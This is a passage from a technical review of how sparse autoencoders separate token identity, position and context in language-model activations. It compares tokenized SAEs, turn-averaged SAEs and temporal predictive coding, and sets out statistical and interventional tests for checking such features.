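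In the tokenized SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any token presented alone. Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from each of several SAEs on a scale from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep semantics), without knowing which SAE each feature came from. With tokenization, the average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for standard ones. They warn that 20 features is a small sample.

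Presenting a token alone always puts it at position 1, so a feature that fires on " the" only after position 50 won't fire and will appear to depend on context. The forum version of *Tokenized SAEs* acknowledges in a footnote that a strong positional bias could produce this result. Repeating the test with the token at several positions, after unrelated words, would help.

The table adds 3–5% to training time. In GPT-2 small it holds 38.6 million numbers, which triples the size of an SAE with 12,288 features and doubles the size of one with 24,576. Tokenized SAEs also tend to have more features that never fire, between 10% and 50% at layers 5 to 10.

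### Fifty thousand extra vectors

A commenter in the discussion of *Tokenized SAEs* objected that the table makes the dictionary much larger. A tokenized SAE with 12,288 features has over 62,000 vectors available for reconstruction, so comparing it with an ordinary SAE of 12,288 features may only show that more vectors help.

The reply was that a tokenized SAE with 6,144 features outperforms an ordinary one with 49,152. Counting its token lookup table, the tokenized SAE still has 56,401 vectors, about 15% more than the ordinary one, but a difference that small is unlikely to account for the result. The short training is a bigger concern, because both SAEs were trained on only 130 million tokens and the ordinary one was still improving slightly faster than the tokenized one near the end.

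The sweep over dictionary sizes also had a bug that left the tables at their starting values in most of the tokenized SAEs. This would have made tokenized SAEs look worse, so it doesn't explain their advantage.

The commenter then proposed a stricter test, which would compare the tokenized SAE with an ordinary SAE that has roughly as many features as the tokenized one has vectors in total. Both would be trained on 300 million tokens. The ordinary SAE would have 30 active features and the tokenized one 29, because the table's vector effectively counts as one more. If the two performed equally well, the tokenized SAE would still be faster to train, and 50,000 of its vectors would already have a known trigger. If the tokenized SAE performed worse, one vector per token would be a poor arrangement. The reply called the proposal completely fair, but no such test seems to have been published.

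Ordinary SAEs don't appear to learn this arrangement on their own. In the SAE with 49,152 features, only about a quarter of the features resembled a vector from the table, even though there were almost enough features for every token to have its own. Rare tokens probably share features. The table is similarly redundant, since "The" and " The" get nearly the same vector. A later part of the model that reads the table's direction for " 9" may therefore be responding to numbers in general rather than to " 9" in particular.

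### Averaging over a whole turn

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) suppress token identity without a lookup table, which would need a vector for each token. They average the residual stream over each turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the assistant) and train an SAE on these averages, written $\bar{x}$. An average has the same number of dimensions as a single residual stream vector, so the SAE's architecture and loss stay the same.

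Suppose, for illustration, that each token contributes a part of length 10 in its own direction, and the topic contributes a part of length 3 that is the same for every token. The token part is larger in any single vector, but averaging over 100 different tokens reduces it to a length of about 10/√100 = 1, while the topic part stays at 3.

In a turn of four tokens, however, the token parts average to a vector of length 5, so features for very short turns may still be about particular words. The token parts of repeated words don't cancel either. The average also depends on position, because it includes the positional mean for each position the turn covers, and these means differ between the first message and the tenth.

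Averaging over a turn discards where in the turn a feature was active. A feature direction with strength 50 on one token out of 500 contributes 0.1 to the average, as does a direction with strength 0.1 on every token. An SAE trained on the average cannot distinguish these cases. Der and colleagues also note that models concentrate some information at particular tokens, such as the full stop after a sentence, and that a plain average gives those tokens no extra weight.

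### What the turn-averaged features describe

The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and SAEs with 32,768 features, of which 128 are active on average. Each training epoch used 1.58 million turn averages, compared with 266 million token vectors for an ordinary SAE on the same data.

One example is an assistant's claim that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. In the turn-averaged SAE, a feature described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" was active, while the ordinary SAE's active features were about digits and numerical reasoning. But a language model wrote that description after reading the feature's strongest examples, which were similar puzzles with wrong answers. If the chat model usually gets such puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle itself would get the same description. Changing 95 to the correct answer, 88, would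 show whether the feature responds to the error.

Der and colleagues also ran larger comparisons on 2,000 turns. In one, a language model saw descriptions of a turn's active features and had to pick the turn out of ten. It was right 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% of the time with ordinary features ranked by their highest activation in the turn. Averaging is expected to lower accuracy, because the specific words make a turn easy to recognise.

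In the other comparison, the judge saw a summary of the turn and chose the list of features that described it more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged list to the same ordinary list 79.7% of the time. (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which introduces the work, reports 77% as a preliminary result.) The summary had 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent, and the instructions for writing it discouraged quotation and paraphrase. The comparison therefore favored the kind of information that averaging keeps.

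The result also depends on how the judge is set up. Across all opponents, turn-averaged features won 83.1% of the time in one set-up and 49.1% when the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer. They consider the second set-up unreliable because its verdicts look random. Their argument would be more convincing if that set-up also failed on comparisons with a known answer. Turn-averaged features also score slightly higher on a measure that compares texts numerically, without a judge (0.663 against 0.647 for the best ordinary list).

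A turn-averaged SAE reconstructs individual tokens' vectors worse than an output of all zeros would, with a squared error 1.8 times the vectors' squared length. Der and colleagues tried two ways to represent both the turn and its individual tokens. One trains a second SAE on $x_t - \bar{x}$, the difference between each token's vector and the turn's average. With 128 active features in total, this method had an error per token of 0.212, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary SAE.

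This split has another drawback, since $\bar{x}$ includes tokens that come later in the turn. At the first word of an answer, the difference therefore depends on words the model hasn't produced yet, so it describes the finished text rather than what the model had computed at that point.

The other way is a nested SAE, in which half of the features must reconstruct the turn average and all of them together must reconstruct each token. Its error per token was 0.167, almost as low as the ordinary SAE's, and it still shows where each feature fires. But the judge preferred its lists in only 31.5% of comparisons, even with the better of two ways of ranking the features.

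### Do sparse autoencoders treat positions as independent?

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the trouble to an assumption in the loss. An SAE's loss adds up an error and a sparsity penalty $R$ at each position, with no term that connects one position to another. One can read the penalty as the negative logarithm of a probability, so that adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

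$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{T} \exp\bigl(-\lambda R(z_i)\bigr)$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of feature activations at position $i$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Under a product of this form, the activations at different positions are independent and follow the same distribution.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, up to 80% of the variance of an activation vector lies in the space spanned by the 500 vectors before it. Chance would explain only about 22% in Gemma, because 500 random directions span that share of its 2,304 dimensions. The number of dimensions that the vectors occupy also grows with position, so a fixed number of active features may be too few late in a text.

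It is less clear how much harm the assumption does. The assumption is only a preference in the loss, which the data can override. The position features at GPT-2's input violate it about as badly as possible, because each fires only in its own range of positions, yet an ordinary SAE learned them. The argument seems stronger for TopK SAEs in deeper layers, where the number of active features can't grow with the context.

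### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose to split each vector into a part that the earlier text predicts and a part that is new at the current token:

$$x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

Both parts use the same dictionary $D$. An attention layer compares the current vector with the earlier ones and computes the predictable code $z_p$ as a weighted average of their codes. The method then subtracts $D z_p$ from the vector and applies an ordinary sparse encoder to the remainder to get the new code $z_n$. The sparsity constraint applies only to $z_n$, so $z_p$ can have many active entries.

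They call this Temporal Feature Analysis. The conference version of *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) renamed it Temporal SAE, which is confusing because Bhalla and colleagues had already used that name for an SAE trained to give neighbouring tokens similar activations.

The method reconstructs Gemma's vectors as well as ordinary SAEs do. Its error on web text is 0.139, the same as BatchTopK's, and TopK's is 0.144. To see what each part captures, the researchers split the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and computed a similarity score between 0 and 1.

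| Code | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

In a children's story, ordinary SAE codes grouped the occurrences of "and" together, while the predictable code grouped each "and" with the words around it. The predictable code's groups also roughly matched the events of the story. This difference between the codes is the clearest sign that token identity goes mostly into the new part.

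The method doesn't guarantee this. The current vector determines which earlier vectors the attention layer uses, so at " the" it could select earlier occurrences of " the" and copy their token part. The token would then count as predictable. Comparing a word's first occurrence in a text with its later ones would show how often this happens.

The predictable part may also contain more than context. On web text, it makes up 80% of the reconstruction by length but explains only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the new part. Lubana and colleagues attribute the difference to slow contextual information, which affects the average more than the changes. A vector shared by all texts would also produce this difference, because it is perfectly predictable and has no variance.

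One experiment tested the predictable part by intervening on it. The model read a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, and the researchers replaced the code for the current node with the code for another node. The model's predictions changed as the graph implied for four of nine nodes. No other code allowed such an edit.

Training can fail when the new part captures everything, leaving the predictable part unused. This often happened with Llama models until BatchTopK replaced TopK. The method also worked less well at layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, perhaps because by then the model has turned context into a prediction of the next token.

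### Where position goes

None of the three methods was designed to remove position, and they treat it differently.

| | Tokenized SAE | Turn-averaged SAE | Predictable and new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | In the lookup table | Mostly averaged out | Mostly in the new part |
| Position | Left to the dictionary | Averaged over the turn | Probably in the predictable part |
| Topic and style | Left to the dictionary | Kept | Mostly in the predictable part |
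| Place where something happens | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Main cost | Memory and more dead features | No reconstruction of single tokens | A dense code and less stable training |

The positional means follow a smooth curve, so earlier vectors predict most of the current mean, which explains the last entry for position. Lubana and colleagues found a sign of this in chat transcripts, where only the predictable code arranged tokens smoothly from early to late. Anyone using that code to study topics would therefore need to subtract the positional means first.

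For a tokenized SAE, a second lookup table could do this during training, with one vector for each position:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t) + W_{\text{pos}}(i)$$

The second table would add about 197,000 parameters in GPT-2 small for texts of 256 tokens, the length Dooms and Wilhelm trained on, compared with 38.6 million in the first. There would then be little need for the dictionary to represent the average effect of either token or position, so it would mainly represent their interaction and the effects of context.

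## Checking that a separation is real

In ordinary text, token, position and context vary together, so a feature that depends on one of them can also score highly for another. The most direct check is to take an input on which the feature fires, change one of the three, and run the model again.

### Swap tests

| Feature | Same token, new position | Same position, new token | Same token and position, new earlier text |
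|---|---|---|---|
| Token-dependent | No change | Changes | No change |
| Position-dependent | Changes | No change | No change |
| Mixed, such as one for an early " the" | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Context-dependent | Varies | Varies | Changes |

The first two results vary across context features because some of these features also depend on the token or position. A feature for French text may fire on every word of a French text, while a feature for " court" in legal texts stops firing when another word replaces " court".

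The feature has to be active before the swap. A feature for " weather" is inactive on both " dog" and " cat", so swapping one for the other changes nothing, and the feature seems not to depend on the token. A single swap also can't show that a feature doesn't depend on something. The " court" feature stays active when the text before the word is swapped for another legal text, and stops only when the new text is about tennis.

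Editing the list of tokens is safer than editing the text. Replacing " dog" with a long word in the text may turn one token into three, which shifts every later token by two positions.

The most drastic context swap is to delete nearly all of the earlier text. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that a minority of features at layer 8 of GPT-2 did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. These features probably need a longer or rarer context. Deleting the earlier text also moves the token to the beginning, so the test changes both context and position.

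### Moving a token also changes its context

Moving " dog" from position 10 to position 60 means adding 50 tokens before it, and any of them could affect the feature.

The remedy is to average the feature's activation over many openings. For example, we can put a short passage that ends in " dog" after 100 unrelated openings of one length and 100 of another, then compare the average activation on " dog" for the two lengths. Suppose the average is 4.1 when " dog" is at position 20 and 2.0 when it is at position 100, with a standard deviation of 1.5 across openings at each position. Each average then has a standard error of 0.15, and the difference of 2.1 is about ten times its standard error of 0.21. A difference of 0.2 could easily come from the choice of openings.

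Averaging over different openings removes the effect of their content but not of their length. A feature that responds to the number of full stops so far would still rise with position. Running the test again with random tokens, or with one token repeated many times, helps distinguish such a feature from one that follows position itself.

In GPT-2, you can change a token's position without adding text, because the model gets its position embeddings from a lookup table. For example, the same eight tokens can receive the embeddings for positions 50 to 57 instead of 0 to 7. This keeps the context fixed, but GPT-2 wasn't trained on texts that begin at position 50, so the feature might be reacting to the unfamiliar input. In a rotary model, this shift has no effect because the differences between positions stay the same.

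### Shuffling the position labels

Swap tests take some work for each feature, so they usually come after a search has produced a list of candidates. Some candidates will be on the list by chance. To estimate how many, one can shuffle the position labels, recompute every feature's score, and repeat this many times. The shuffled scores show what the search would find if activation and position were unrelated.

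Suppose a feature counts as positional if its score is higher than 99% of its shuffled scores. A feature that ignores position then has a 1% chance of passing. With 24,576 such features, about 246 would pass. If the layer also has 50 true position features and all of them pass, 83% of the 296 features that pass are false positives.

The roughly 50 position features that Chughtai and Lau found at GPT-2's input don't have this problem, because their grid is complete. The number of true position features in deeper layers is unknown.

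*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment of 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for their number. For interpretability the paper recommends the usual formula for a p-value from $B$ shuffles:

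$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}$$

With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.01 for 100 shuffles. The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 24,576 features, it requires a p-value of about 0.000002, which takes about 490,000 shuffles. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the selected features. If 50 features are truly positional and the limit is 5%, their p-values must be about 0.0001 or lower, which takes about 10,000 shuffles.

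A method that takes less computation is to apply each shuffle of the labels to all features at once and record only the highest score. This requires first dividing each feature's scores by its typical shuffled score, so that strong features don't dominate. A feature passes if its real score exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima. A few hundred shuffles are enough because the cut-off is only a 95th percentile. The chance of getting any false positives is about 5%.

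However, ordinary shuffling underestimates how large chance correlations can be when a feature fires in long runs. Suppose a feature is on for 64 tokens, off for the next 64, and so on through a long text, and that 100 samples of 128 tokens each start at a random point. The feature does not depend on position in the sample, but its correlation with position still has a standard deviation of about 0.05 from chance alone. Shuffling individual labels breaks up the runs and gives a standard deviation of only 0.009, so a chance correlation of 0.05 would look highly significant. A better null rotates each sample's labels by a random amount, with the last position wrapping round to the first, which keeps the runs intact and gives the correct standard deviation of 0.05.

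Shuffling also can't detect a confound. If capitalised words are more common early in a text, a feature for capitalised words will beat its shuffled scores easily, because shuffling destroys the link between capitals and position too. To test for position with token held fixed, one can exchange labels only among occurrences of the same token. The feature's average at each position then stays the same in every shuffle if it fires equally on all occurrences of a token, so it no longer passes. (A feature that depends on context could still pass.)

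Shuffling labels also works for token identity. It shows how much variance rare tokens appear to explain by chance, an error that held-out estimation avoids.

### Comparing with random networks

A feature can pass all of these tests without showing that the model learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models, to see what the models' training contributed. In one version they replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In another they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest. A third was the model before its first training step.

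To measure whether a feature responds to only a few tokens, they took its strongest examples and added up its activation on each token. If $q_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t$$

A feature that fires only on " tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits.

Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, so later features were less tied to single tokens. In the random models it tended to be lower and didn't show this increase. For example, in the largest model with trained embeddings but random layers, one feature at layer 24 had its strongest activations all on " tasks". When the embeddings were random too, a feature at layer 20 fired on "Stark".

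This can happen even with untrained embeddings, because each token still has the same random vector every time it occurs, and random layers seem to preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find. Heap and colleagues ran a further control that supports this explanation. They gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, and entropy was high throughout.

Finding token features in a deep layer is therefore weak evidence that the earlier layers learned to detect tokens. But a feature that fires on " tasks" in every context and position is still correctly described as a token feature, whether or not the model has been trained.

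Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, then scored how well the descriptions identified the tokens on which the features fired. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. In random models, features with low entropy tended to have the best descriptions. Only the trained models also had accurately described features that fired on many different tokens.

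Entropy also has limits. A feature that fires on " court" only in legal texts has an entropy of 0, although it depends on context. One that fires on every token from position 40 to 80 has a high entropy, although it isn't abstract. Because Heap and colleagues used only each feature's strongest examples, their measure also leaves out weak activations on other tokens. They describe it as preliminary and not a direct measure of abstractness.

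They also didn't look for position features. In GPT-2 with trained embeddings and random layers, position features would probably survive much as token features do. Even a randomly initialized rotary model might have some for the first few positions, because the causal mask and the BOS token are enough to tell those positions apart. A claim that a model has learned to track position therefore needs this control too.

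*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same comparison to probes. The researchers predicted parts of speech from each layer of BERT and from 100 versions with random weights. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. They caution that the other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and passes through random layers.

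### Repeating the search with another SAE

Some of the features a search finds may also depend on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Their features overlap less as the dictionary size or the number of active features increases. They overlap more after longer training, and more for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. A count of position features from a single large SAE may therefore not replicate, and the simplest check is to train another SAE with a different seed.

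Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features, the group that includes their position features, come from the residual stream or from SAE training. They removed the directions that dense features use at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. If training produced dense features regardless of the input, they should have reappeared in other directions, but very few did. When the researchers instead removed the directions of the same number of non-dense features, many dense features remained. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The test covered dense features as a group at one late layer, so it doesn't show that each position feature is a separate part of the stream.

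### Removing and replacing positional vectors

The tests so far measure what a feature responds to. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires changing the activations during a forward pass.

Dong and colleagues did this with whole vectors. They removed one of three parts from the value vectors of the first four or so tokens: the average at each position, $m + p_i$; only $p_i$; or the remainder, which they treat as content. The table gives perplexity (lower is better).

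| Removed from the first tokens | TinyLlama, no positional encoding | TinyLlama, rotary | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.56 | 6.06 | 6.74 |
| Whole average, $m+p_i$ | over 1,000 | 12.28 | 17.20 |
| Only $p_i$ | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Remainder | 8.20 | 6.63 | 17.6 |

In the TinyLlama model with no positional encoding, removing the positional part of the first few tokens ruined its predictions, while removing their content had little effect. Removing the positional part of the tokens after them, up to position 256, raised perplexity only to 13.36. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first tokens serve as anchors from which later tokens get their position.

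The results for the rotary models are harder to interpret, because subtracting only $p_i$ does more damage than subtracting the whole average. This may be because heads give the first token a large share of their attention, while its value vector normally adds little. Subtracting the whole average leaves almost nothing at the first token, so its value vector still adds little. Subtracting only $p_i$ leaves $m$, so every head that attends to the first token now adds an average value vector to the stream. If so, the damage comes from this addition as much as from the loss of position. In Llama-3-8B, removing the content of the first tokens also does about as much damage as removing their whole positional average, so the contrast in the first column doesn't hold for this model.

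Removal from queries and keys had a more specific effect: it eliminated the high attention to the first tokens in Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, much as it had in TinyLlama.

Replacing the positional part is a better test than removing it, because the new vector can stay within the model's normal range. Dong and colleagues used this on texts longer than the 2,048 tokens on which they had trained TinyLlama. In the version without positional encoding, they took the positional averages from within the training range, stretched them over the longer text, and put them in place of the originals at layer 4:

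$$\hat{x}_i = x_i - (m+p_i) + \alpha\,(m+p_{i/r})$$

Here $r$ is the stretching factor and $\alpha$ a multiplier close to 1. With $r=2$, the token at position 3,000 gets the average for position 1,500. (The actual procedure leaves the first four tokens unchanged and interpolates between neighbouring averages.)

On a collection of books, the original model's perplexity was 11.9 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. Stretching the averages by a factor of two changed these to 13.5 and 15.6. In a second model, trained from scratch without positional encoding, stretching by a factor of five lowered perplexity at 8,192 tokens from 1,079 to 44.

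The content of the vectors at layer 4 was the same before and after, which is good evidence that unfamiliar positional vectors caused much of the failure. Dong and colleagues chose the layer, $r$ and $\alpha$ partly by perplexity, but tuning alone is unlikely to account for such a large improvement. Adding wrong positional vectors of the same length would have been a useful control. Multiplying all attention scores by 1.2 also prevented the failure in the first model, with a perplexity of 17.1 at 4,096 tokens. This supports the same conclusion, because it stretched the positional averages by a factor of about 2.6 without any direct edit to them.

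These replacements worked in models that the researchers had trained themselves, without positional encoding. In rotary models, positions beyond the training length also produce rotation angles that the model wasn't trained on, so restoring the positional vectors might not be enough. In the rotary model Llama-3-8B, Dong and colleagues observed that a measure of attention to the first token fell from 0.47 within the 8,192-token window to 0.005 in the last quarter of a text twice that length, while perplexity rose above 1,000.

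Any such experiment should treat the first position separately. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that SAEs reconstruct the vector at the first position with unusually small error relative to the vector's length, but that replacing it with its reconstruction harms predictions more than the same replacement at other positions. Someone who removes a feature from the reconstruction at every position could mistake this harm for the effect of removing the feature.

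### When several features carry the same information

A model may still use a feature even if removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example that can be restated for position. Suppose features A and B are both 1 at early positions and 0 at late ones, and the model treats a token as early if either feature is on.

| Intervention | Early token | Late token |
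|---|---|---|
| None | Early | Late |
| Turn A off | Early | Late |
| Turn B off | Early | Late |
| Turn both off | Late | Late |
| Turn A on | Early | Early |
| Turn B on | Early | Early |

Turning off feature A or feature B alone changes nothing, so separate ablations would suggest that neither matters. Turning off both shows that at least one matters, but not which one. Turning A on at a late position shows that A can determine the result by itself, and the same goes for B.

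Real networks have the same kind of redundancy, as Mannes and colleagues found in image models. Some twenty position features have over a million subsets, too many to test. Researchers can instead remove the whole group, or activate features one at a time at positions where they are normally silent. Neither method guarantees a full answer, because features outside the group may carry the same information, and a feature activated artificially may have an effect even if the model doesn't normally rely on it.

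A large effect from removing a feature is also ambiguous, because removal takes away everything in the feature's direction. If that direction also contains some content, the damage may have nothing to do with position. A change of the predicted kind is more convincing than a large one. If a feature tracks line length, removing it should change predictions mainly where a line is about to end, and removing an equally strong feature that doesn't track position should not have this effect.

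### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state what they are estimating, how uncertain it is, and which other explanations remain. For a separation of token from position features, this means reporting:

- the model, the layer, and the SAE's size, activation function and seed;
- the text, the length of the samples, where they start, and how the analysis treated BOS and the first position;
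- the starting point for counting position, and whether tokens count equally or by frequency;
- the score, its cut-off, the number of features searched, and the number that would pass by chance;
- the results of the swap tests, including how many features were mixed or fitted no category;
- the result of the same search on a version of the model with random weights;
- for each intervention, what the researchers removed or replaced, at which positions, and what happened when they did the same to comparable features.
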